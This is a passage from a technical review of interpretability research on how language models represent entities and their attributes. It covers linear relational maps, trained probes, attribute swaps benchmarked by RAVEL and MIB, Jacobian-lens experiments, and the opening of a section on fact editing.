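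These findings are consistent with a state that many computations read, but not with the simplest version of it. The computations draw on a series of vectors that changes from layer to layer, and some start before the series is complete. Different relations also use the layers in different proportions, so the computation that retrieves the country and the one that retrieves the language may read from different layers. An experimenter who replaces the vector at only one layer could therefore change one answer but not the other, even if both attributes belong to the same state.

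## Linear maps: what can be read from an entity's representation

If the vector at the end of "Miles Davis" contains the instrument he played, a fixed formula should be able to extract it, and the same formula should work for other musicians. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with one formula per relation:

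LRE(s) = W s + b

Here s is the entity representation at some layer, W is a square matrix and b is a constant vector. The result estimates o, the last-layer vector at the final token, which the model converts into its next word. LRE stands for linear relational embedding, a term Paccanaro and Hinton introduced in 2001 for representing relations as matrices. Strictly speaking, the map is affine rather than linear because it adds b.

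### Taking the map from the model's own computation

Hernandez and colleagues derive W from the model, whereas a linear probe learns its weights from examples. Let F(s) be the output vector that the model computes when the vector at the name is s and the prompt continues with "plays the". F passes through many layers and is far from linear overall, but it is nearly linear close to any one point. Its slope at that point is the Jacobian J, a table of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j measures how much the i-th number of the output changes when the j-th number of s increases slightly. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so this table has almost 17 million entries.

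A Jacobian at one musician describes the model only near that musician. The researchers therefore average over eight of them, s₁ to s₈, which gives

LRE(s) = average of F(sᵢ) + average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is an average answer, the same for every musician, and the second adjusts it for the musician in question. In practice the adjustment is too weak, and Rohweder and colleagues point out that the map then returns much the same answer for everyone. Hernandez and colleagues correct this by multiplying W by a constant. In GPT-J, a constant of 2.25 raised the average score from 43 to 59 percent.

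That score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top choice for the first token of the answer. It measures how well the map imitates the model, not whether the answer is true. A second measure, causality, uses the map in reverse. The researchers calculate which change to s should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", make that change inside the model and check whether the model now answers "guitar".

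### Capitals and fathers

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, 26 of them factual, and used only facts that the model recalled correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the relations. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 on 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and found a similar spread. These are some of the results:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness in GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (%) |
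|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92 | 92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88 | 87.5 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76 | 95 |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65 | 92 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58 | 40 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21 | 54 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14 | 7 |
| Person's father | 968 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6 | 5 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues also include facts that the model gets wrong. They also choose the layer and the multiplier for each relation using the same subjects they score, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

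Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The 87.5 percent for capitals comes from fewer than ten countries. Rohweder and colleagues separately tested the map on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model names all 22 capitals correctly, but the map found only 12. It did worse on countries that appear less often in text, where it sometimes returned the country's own name or a famous city elsewhere, such as Paris for Morocco. For a person's university, faithfulness is 59 percent, but OLMo-3-7B begins its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that returned this word for everyone would score about the same.

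The low scores are more surprising. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so those facts are in its weights, yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6 percent of its answers, whichever layer they started from. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. But size alone can't be the obstacle, because linear maps read the answers almost perfectly in the one-layer models of Ravfogel and colleagues, where every relation had 4,096 possible answers. Those maps were fitted to thousands of subjects, however, while Hernandez and colleagues used only eight.

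When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same kind of map to the name's input embedding in GPT-J, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was much lower. For pretrained models, this favours Hypothesis C, in which a lookup fills the state, over Hypothesis B, in which the embeddings already contain the attributes. The researchers also gave GPT-J the name alone, without indicating a relation. The maps worked about as well as before, so the model does not need the question in its prompt to produce a vector from which a map can extract the answer.

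### A lookup hidden inside the map

A faithful map does not prove that the attribute is in s, because W summarises everything the model does after s. For a country's language, layer 1 worked best in GPT-J, and nearly all of the network, including most of the enrichment, comes after that layer.

Whether W can hide a lookup depends on the kind of lookup. In the table of twelve facts where each neuron responds to one city and one relation, only one neuron is active for "Vienna" and "language", so the Jacobian there contains only the entry for Vienna's language. Averaging the Jacobians for eight cities gives a map with only those eight entries, which fails on a ninth city. Faithfulness on new subjects is therefore evidence against this kind of lookup.

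By contrast, an associative memory made of a single matrix has the same Jacobian at every city. That Jacobian is the whole matrix, so it contains the entries for all cities. If attention heads store facts in their weights in this way, as Geva and colleagues found that some do, the map could be faithful even if s only identified the city.

A trained probe avoids this problem, because it can't contain a stored entry for a subject outside its training data.

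### Fewer readers than relations

The linear relational embedding, in its pure form, has a separate map for each relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether these maps are really different by applying each one to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps on the true answers instead of deriving them from Jacobians, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

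Most maps worked best on their own relation, but many also worked on others, and the maps fell into groups that worked on each other's relations. One group includes the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish, and another includes the maps for antonyms of adjectives and of nouns. Christ and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than represent individual relations.

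Some groups are better evidence than others. The maps for three relations about gender could be swapped and still score around 65 percent, but with only two possible answers, guessing would already be right about half the time. Another group contains maps that mostly copy a word from the name, which is enough to identify the manufacturer of a chip or the mathematician after whom a theorem is named. The "country" group is more informative, because if one map can extract the country from the vectors of both cities and dishes, the model must represent this attribute in a similar format for different kinds of entity.

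The maps are also far larger than necessary. For GPT-J, the 47 matrices have 788 million entries. Christ and colleagues trained a network with fewer than a million parameters to generate all of them, and it imitated the relations better than the Jacobian maps did. Part of the saving comes from overlap between relations. The network could produce working maps for relations left out of training only if a very similar relation had been included.

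If one reader extracts "country" for many relations, something else has to distinguish the country where a person was born from the country where they died. Rohweder and colleagues found that the constant part of the map likely does this. They split each map into an anchor, which is the same for all subjects, and a subject term, which depends on s. They then combined the anchor for capitals with the subject term from the map for largest cities. This combination produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map. The reverse combination produced 8 largest cities, compared with 12 for the original. The anchors alone produced none.

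So the subject term for Australia seems to supply cities associated with Australia, and the anchor shifts the output towards Canberra or Sydney. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a similar division between subject heads and relation heads in Pythia. Hybrids of the maps for athletes' sports and playing positions also worked about as well as the originals. However, the test is small, and a subject term from the map for currencies preserved only about half of the correct answers, so the terms are not always interchangeable.

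The constant matters more for facts than for grammar. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, removed it from maps for GPT-J. Faithfulness fell from 95 to 90 percent for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61 to 40 percent for all other relations.

These results concern approximations that researchers fitted to the models, and the models themselves may divide the computation differently. Still, the results suggest that models probably don't use a separate mechanism to read each relation from an entity's representation. A few general mechanisms, combined with a signal about what kind of answer the sentence needs, would explain most of the results.

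### Predicting which relations are readable

Rohweder and colleagues argue that differences in faithfulness come mainly from the subject's vector rather than the relation. To test this, they built a readout that doesn't use the relation. Their "entity lens" is a variant of the Jacobian lens, a method for translating internal vectors into words. For Russia, it uses the neutral prompt "Russia is known for", averages the Jacobians at several other countries, and applies the average to what distinguishes Russia's vector from theirs. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and the researchers then look up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked for, say, Russia's capital.

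A relation's map tends to be more faithful when the relation's answers rank higher for the typical subject. Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation is 0.74. It stays between 0.70 and 0.80 with any one type of subject left out, and it does not disappear with controls for how common the answer tokens are or how many subjects share an answer.

Of the seven models tested, OLMo-3-7B gave the highest correlation and GPT-J gave the lowest, at 0.43. The correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across different wordings. In three of the models, treating the subject's vector as if it came from the last layer predicted faithfulness at least as well as the lens did.

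Rohweder and colleagues checked this independently by letting the model write freely about each subject. Its texts mentioned a city's country in 96 percent of cases but a person's father in only 11 percent. The lens also usually ranks fathers far down its list. The attributes the model readily mentions thus tend to be the ones a linear map can read.

The lens works less well for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the linear map is only 0.24. One reason is that the vector may represent a different entity from the one the researchers had in mind. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token is the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for its whistleblowing service. A wrong answer in such a case comes from a failure to identify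 the person, so it isn't evidence of how the model stores facts about him.

Training data may explain why some attributes are more prominent than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and their answers occur in the same stretch of training text. They studied 25 factual relations in two OLMo models and GPT-J, and for OLMo they repeated the measurements at eight points in training. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality of its map, compared with 0.66 for the count of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the count of the answers alone.

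Causality was above 90 percent once the average pair had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it did not matter when in training a relation reached this count. Some relations had good maps even at lower counts.

This could mean that models store common facts in an entity state and rare ones differently, but the evidence is correlational. Models also recall frequent facts best, and Merullo and colleagues found that recall accuracy rises with the quality of the maps. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between joint frequency and faithfulness. They counted whole documents and used faithfulness rather than causality, so the two results don't contradict each other.

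### Probes with more training data

Eight examples may be too few to find a linear map even when one exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared Jacobian maps with probes trained on thousands of examples. Each probe takes the model's vector for a sentence and learns to reproduce the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers to a question about that sentence. The questions concerned the sentence's language, its tense, whether it states an opinion and whether it is true. These are properties of sentences, not entities, so the results are more relevant to the method than to factual recall.

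The trained probes found linear structure for language and tense that the Jacobian maps missed, while the two methods performed similarly for truth. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which differed between the methods. Even so, a Jacobian map's low faithfulness doesn't show that the information is missing from the vector.

Valer and colleagues also found large differences between models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's own answers, the probe for language scored 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.62 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Language and tense were readable from the early layers, while truth was easiest to read in the middle layers. Wording had a modest effect in Llama, where asking the language question in Italian lowered the score by about 7 points. In Gemma, replacing "true or false" with "yes or no" or "valid or invalid" changed the results considerably,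 especially in the early layers. Any single score for a relation's linearity therefore applies only to one model, layer and wording.

Ravfogel and colleagues compiled 42 relations for 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and tested five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. For each relation and layer, they trained a probe on 80 percent of the subjects to map the subject's vector to the output vector of the answer's first token. They tested the probe on the remaining subjects, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer.

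The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. An answer in first place counts as 1 and one in second place as 0.5. For people, the average over the five models was 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 at layer 0, the input embeddings. At the best layer, the right answer came first in 58 to 66 percent of cases. The other categories scored between 0.44 (films) and 0.58 (companies). Scores usually rose through the middle of the network and then levelled off, as one would expect if enrichment adds attributes layer by layer.

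Because a language model had generated these facts, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test with T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with the Wikidata database. They used three of the models and only facts that each model could recall. On average, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have been right in 14 to 18 percent. Accuracy again varied widely by type of fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes identified the language a person speaks in 86 percent of cases but the place of birth in only 35 percent.

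At layer 0, a probe scores 0.44 without any stored knowledge of the person. Names carry information about gender, language and country of birth, and three of the seven relations for people concern these attributes. The seven relations don't include father or mother, for which the Jacobian maps did worst. Some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.69 must reflect knowledge that the model has looked up, but some may come from combining the parts of a name, since a first name and surname together are a better clue to nationality than either alone. Running the same probes on invented names would help to separate these two effects.

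### What a readable attribute can establish

If the entity-state account is right, many attributes should be readable from the name's vector. Common attributes can be read from it with the maps and probes, so for these attributes it is hard to defend the strictest form of Hypothesis A, in which the vector only identifies the entity.

The evidence is much weaker against lookup in general, because the same attributes can be read whether an earlier lookup added them or the embedding contained them from the start. The two cases differ only in the layer at which the attributes become readable, and the rise in readability through the middle layers suggests that a lookup has taken place.

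This fits the view of Rohweder and colleagues that lookup and geometric storage can coexist. They also predict that a linear map will be faithful to the extent that the attribute is prominent in the enriched vector. The entity lens results fit this prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that these results are correlational and don't show that the maps use the same information as the lens.

Information that can be read from an entity's representation may not affect the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and left the model to complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model gave the true answer in 2 percent of cases. The linear map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, still ranked the true answer first in 54 percent and among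 the top three in 71 percent. Causality scores are better evidence that the model uses the information.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. The low scores for fathers, mothers and CEOs may mean that these facts are never in the state and that the model retrieves them only after it has processed the relation, as in Hypothesis A. The low ranks in the entity lens and the free texts that seldom mention a father both support this explanation. But the attributes could also be present in a form that a linear map can't read, or that eight examples are too few to reveal. They might also be spread over several layers, since Hochman and colleagues found that a single vector often can't replace the whole sequence. Training probes on thousands of fathers and scoring complete names instead of first tokens would narrow down these possibilities. The current evidence for an entity state covers an entity's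 most prominent attributes, and how models store the rest remains unknown.

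## Swaps: replacing one part of an entity's representation

A probe shows only that an attribute is present in a vector. To test whether the model uses the attribute, researchers have to replace it and see whether the answer changes. Overwriting the whole vector at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo" can't separate Hypothesis A from B and C, because every answer about Paris should change whether the vector holds the city's attributes or only identifies the city. Researchers instead need to replace one attribute and leave the rest of the Paris representation unchanged.

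Such swaps worked well in the small models trained on invented facts, in which the researchers knew the location of the state. In a pretrained model, researchers first have to find the part of the vector that holds the attribute.

### One swap and three questions

Suppose that a researcher has found a set of directions that hold the continent in the vectors of cities. Let Q be a matrix with these directions as its columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The swap is then

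new vector = Paris + Q Qᵀ (Tokyo − Paris)

Multiplying by Q Qᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the two cities that lies along the chosen directions. The new vector therefore matches Tokyo in those directions and Paris in all others. The researcher makes this change while the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", "People in Paris speak" and "Paris is in the country of":

| Hypothesis | Continent | Language | Country |
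|---|---|---|---|
| A: one entry per subject-relation pair | Europe | French | France |
| B, or C after the lookup: a state with separate attributes | Asia | French | France |
| Coherent entity state | Asia | Probably no longer French | Probably no longer France |

Under A, swapping in a large enough piece of Tokyo's vector could still make the model treat the city as Tokyo, but then all three answers would change together. A can't easily explain a change in the continent answer alone.

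Swapping the continent gives a vague prediction for a coherent state because a continent doesn't determine a country. Swapping the country is a sharper test because the continent and language should also change if the state is coherent.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a benchmark. It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each (country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent), along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The researchers kept mainly facts the model recalls correctly. They took the replacement vector either from a question about the second entity or from a statement that mentions it, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

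The benchmark scores a swap in two ways. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute to which the model now gives the second entity's answer. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes to which it still gives the first entity's answer. The overall score is their average:

score = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Under this formula, a swap that did nothing would score about 50 percent, because it would fail the tests of change and pass the tests of isolation. A swap that turned Paris completely into Tokyo would also score about 50 percent, because it would pass the tests of change and fail the tests of isolation.

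To find the directions, Huang and colleagues started from an existing method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). It begins with random directions, performs the swap, and adjusts the directions to make the desired answer more probable, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. DAS optimizes only for changing the target attribute, so the swap can also change other attributes. The researchers therefore added a second goal, which is to keep the answers about other attributes the same. They call the result Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS).

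They compared the methods in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers, using the vector at the last token of the entity's name. The scores are averages over the five kinds of entity:

| What the swap replaces | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
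| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a vector from a small number of active features. Swapping its features or the probe's directions did little better than a swap with no effect would. This confirms that the directions from which an attribute is easiest to read do not necessarily control the answer.

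MDAS did better while replacing only about 4 percent of the vector's dimensions, or roughly 160 of 4,096. But its score of 60.1 is still far from clean separation. It could mean, for example, that the swap changed the target attribute in 40 percent of cases and left the others intact in 80 percent. The whole-vector swap scored 40.5, and since Iso can't be negative, its Cause was at most 81 percent. Even the complete vector at one layer did not always transfer the answer, which fits the finding of Hochman and colleagues that later computations often use information from several layers.

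The attributes of cities were better separated in later layers. From about layer 8 on, the MDAS directions for the country were fairly effective at changing it, even in cities that weren't used to find those directions. But Iso was only 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. This favours C over a version of B in which the embeddings already hold separate attributes. At layer 8, much of what distinguishes Paris from Tokyo may still be information about which city it is, so replacing part of it changes many answers. By layer 16, the model has written more of the attributes into their own directions.

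### Attributes that would not separate

The researchers could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Swapping one attribute in a pair tended to change the other, and all five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs. The researchers could, however, separate language from continent.

The link between country and language looks at first like a sign of a coherent entity state. When a swap changes Paris's country to Japan, its language also changes to Japanese, as coherence requires. Huang and colleagues compare these side effects to the ripple effects that researchers look for after editing a fact. RAVEL counts them as failures of isolation, so a model with a perfectly coherent state would score poorly.

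Latitude and longitude make this interpretation less convincing, because they are inseparable even though a city's latitude is little help in predicting its longitude. Of the pairs of city attributes that Huang and colleagues compare, this one is the least correlated. Both attributes have numbers as answers, so the model may store them in a shared format or read them with shared components.

Country and continent are also a problem for the coherent account, because a country completely determines its continent. With plain DAS, swapping any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and timezone too. Swapping along the directions for the continent changed the timezone 62 percent of the time. MDAS, which penalises such side effects, made them small. If later layers computed the continent from the country, swapping the country would change the continent whichever directions were used.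 The model therefore probably doesn't compute the continent from the country after the layer of the swap. It may still do so earlier, while filling in the vector, in which case the swap comes too late to reveal the connection.

Correlated data could explain the link between country and language without any such inference. Most French-speaking cities in a dataset may be in France, which leaves a method that learns from examples with few that distinguish the two attributes. The language model also learned from similarly correlated text and may have given the attributes overlapping directions. Training a model on invented cities whose languages don't follow their countries would help to show whether correlation or inference is responsible. If swapping a city's country then left its language unchanged, the original link would have come from the correlated data.

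### Newer tests and a weaker result

Two later studies allow a check on whether the method is at fault. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the test for three attributes of cities. Half of their questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so a swap with no effect would again score about 50 percent. These are the scores at the best layer:

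| Attribute | Gemma 2 2B, DAS | Gemma 2 2B, whole vector | Llama 3.1 8B, DAS | Llama 3.1 8B, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Country | 67 | 57 | 64 | 53 |
| Language | 70 | 56 | 70 | 57 |

Partial swaps also beat whole-vector swaps in newer models, and the continent was again easier to isolate than the country or the language. Sparse autoencoder features were no better overall than a selection of the vector's original dimensions. A score of 70 is hard to interpret because it could come from a swap that leaves every other attribute unchanged but changes the language in only 40 percent of the cases where it should.

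Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, examined what such averages hide. They used MDAS to find directions for the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B and then tested swaps between many individual pairs of cities. On new examples, the swaps had the intended results in only 14.3 percent of cases. (The study defines accuracy differently from RAVEL, so this figure is not comparable with the scores above.)

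A graph of the results connects two cities with a line if the swap works in both directions. It has only about 10 percent of the possible lines, concentrated in groups of cities that share a language. Accuracy was about 98 percent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed.

The 98 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. English is the language of both Chicago and Liverpool, so swapping that attribute between them should change nothing, and directions with no influence on language would also pass this test. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS kept the other attributes intact only by losing most of the information about language.

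This makes it harder to treat a city's language as a separate part of its state, at least at one token and in a form a linear method can find. But Hypothesis A would still have to explain the results for continents. A vector could hold the continent as a separate attribute and the language in a form that overlaps with the country.

### Can a trained swap create its own effect?

Even a successful swap may be misleading. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that a method such as DAS can find directions that change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

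Suppose that the first number in a city's vector is 1 for Europe and −1 for Asia, but no later layer reads it. The second number would push the answer towards Asia if it were negative, but it is 0 for every city, because the model gets the continent from somewhere else. Paris is then (1, 0) and Tokyo is (−1, 0). If the researcher swaps the two cities along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the result is

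(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, a value it never takes in normal use, and the model answers "Asia". A search for effective directions would tend to find this diagonal, although the model normally uses neither number to recall a continent.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

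Testing on new entities, as RAVEL does, guards against directions that only fit the training examples. But it wouldn't expose the false direction in the case above, which works for every European city. Swapping the whole vector is a better check there, because it gives (−1, 0), which has no effect since the second number is still 0. In pretrained models, whole-vector swaps at an entity's name do change answers, so the models use the vector there. That makes an illusion less likely for RAVEL, but it doesn't show that the models use the particular directions MDAS found.

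Another precaution is to choose the directions without training them on the answers that the swap should produce.

### Swapping a fact that the prompt leaves out

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) took this approach with questions that require two facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found features for Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the prompt didn't mention the state. When they replaced these features with those of another place, the model answered with that place's capital. The model therefore uses Texas as an intermediate step instead of connecting Dallas directly with Austin.

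Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied such steps with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It extends the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues from single relations to the model's output in general, with an average over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for t′ at or after t

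The matrix J estimates how a small change in a vector at one layer affects the final vectors at the same token and all later tokens. Multiplying an intermediate vector by J converts it into the format of the last layer, and the model's usual output step then turns the result into a ranking of words. So each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at every layer, and adding that direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce the token now or later.

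To swap France for China, the researchers first calculate how much of each direction the vector contains. If it contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, they exchange the two amounts:

new vector = old vector − 4 × France direction + 4 × China direction

Everything outside these two directions stays the same. They usually make the exchange at every token and across a range of layers.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 percent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

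The direction for "spider" might partly encode the number eight, in which case the swap would just replace one answer with another. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

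The researchers also built a second representation of each concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply the concept. A combination of at most 25 J-lens directions reproduced only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in this representation. Swapping this small part changed the answer to 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the larger remainder changed 28 percent of the answers, but only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value. Most of a concept's representation therefore has little influence on this kind of reasoning.

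### One swap and several answers

The two-step questions show only that one later computation uses the intermediate concept. To test whether different computations use the same concept, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that ask for different things. After they replaced France with China, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

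A larger test covered 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap made the correct new answer rank first in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials (53 percent). Swaps were most reliable for countries and among the least reliable for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in its J-lens direction. In those cases, the model may represent most of the concept in another direction, which the swap leaves in place.

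The model's weights also suggest that many components read these directions. MLPs in the middle layers amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions. They don't amplify the directions in which individual neurons write their output any more than random ones.

This is good evidence of fan-out, but it doesn't show that the variable contains any attributes. Exchanging France for China changes which country is represented, so the swap may supply only an identifier that a later lookup combines with each relation, as with the injection of entity cells. RAVEL's swaps test what the state contains more directly, because they try to change a city's continent without changing which city is represented.

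In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model arrives at one entity. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. In the early layers, the vector at that token stayed between those of the two countries, roughly in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to one of the two and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

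If a network only added up attributes, a mixture of France and Japan would stay a mixture. The abrupt switch fits a lookup that selects one entity and returns its state, as in Hypothesis C. Such a lookup could also keep a state consistent in ordinary use, since all the attributes would come from the same country. But a coherent state also requires the other attributes to adjust when someone changes one, and the lookup would not make that adjustment.

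### How reliable is the Jacobian lens?

An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the study found the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but regarded the lens as an approximation to the directions the model uses. Errors in this approximation matter more in swaps than in readouts, because a swap also changes whatever else the direction contains.

The reviewer considered another explanation of the two-step results. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might activate a general notion of Frenchness and a notion of capital cities at the same time, and their sum could give Paris without France ever being a separate step. The earlier effect of the intermediate swap counts against this. But when the reviewer's team reproduced the method in Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate concept worked about equally well for some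 prompts, so the explanation may be right for some facts in some models.

A separate test in GPT-2 compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into words without the matrix J. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium-sized one. More training text didn't help.

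This result doesn't contradict the main findings, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Anthropic's own comparison. It is meant to show concepts the model is using before it answers, and the GPT-2 test did not look for such concepts or try any swaps. The test also found that the J-lens was worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead. That is harder to dismiss, since the lens averages over effects on later tokens. The method may not work well in models this small (124 and 355 million parameters).

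Some support comes from a model of intermediate size. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed the word only after layer 26. However, this is a single readout, and it does not test whether the model uses the representation.

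For factual recall, a more serious limitation is that the J-lens has directions only for single tokens, and most names have several. Gurnee and colleagues made a variant for longer names by averaging the model's vectors at the ends of passages that lead up to the name. Using this variant to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first tokens of the two names could not do this.

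### One fact with two routes

The result that bears most directly on a single state comes from texts whose language the prompt never names. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, followed by one of several tasks, and exchanged Spanish for French in the part of the prompt that set the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
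| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence in it switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there did not indicate whether the model used it.

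*J-Space* interprets this as evidence of at least two routes for the same fact. One makes the language available for naming and further reasoning, and the other supports writing in Spanish. The second route might survive because the swap changed the tokens of the task but not those of the passage, so the model could still copy the language from the Spanish text.

A second experiment partly answers this objection, because the researchers made the swap at every token. They gave the model a passage to continue, with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. But when the model had to state the length of a line, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

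Number words did not appear in the lens during the continuation task, so there was almost nothing to swap. They appeared only when the question required the number. The model thus has the length in one form for breaking lines and produces another form when it has to name the number. This suggests that what a model makes available for general use depends partly on the question, if the question comes before the material.

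The evidence is less direct for stored facts about an entity than for properties of the prompt, such as the language of a passage or the length of a line. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge barely changed. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the fact itself, dropped well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising a fact and producing it may therefore depend on different representations.

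If one fact has two routes, no single variable serves every computation that depends on the fact. B and C can accommodate this if an entity's state consists of several representations, each read by different computations. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found, and the heads that store some facts in their own weights, suggest that it does. In that case, computations share a single vector only within a route.

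It is a bigger problem for a coherent entity state. After the swap, the model describes the passage as French but keeps writing in Spanish. The change spreads as it should within the first route, to the author, the greeting and the currency, but nothing carries it over to the other route or restores the original value. To test whether the same happens with stored facts, researchers could swap the country in the model's representation of a city, let the model write freely about the city, and check whether the spelling, prices and street names in its text follow the new country as readily as its answers to direct questions do.

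## Edits: changing one fact and checking what follows

Unlike a swap, an edit changes the model's weights, so the model should give the new answer in every later run. Engineers want edits so they can correct outdated facts without retraining a model. Researchers also use edits to test how a model stores facts.

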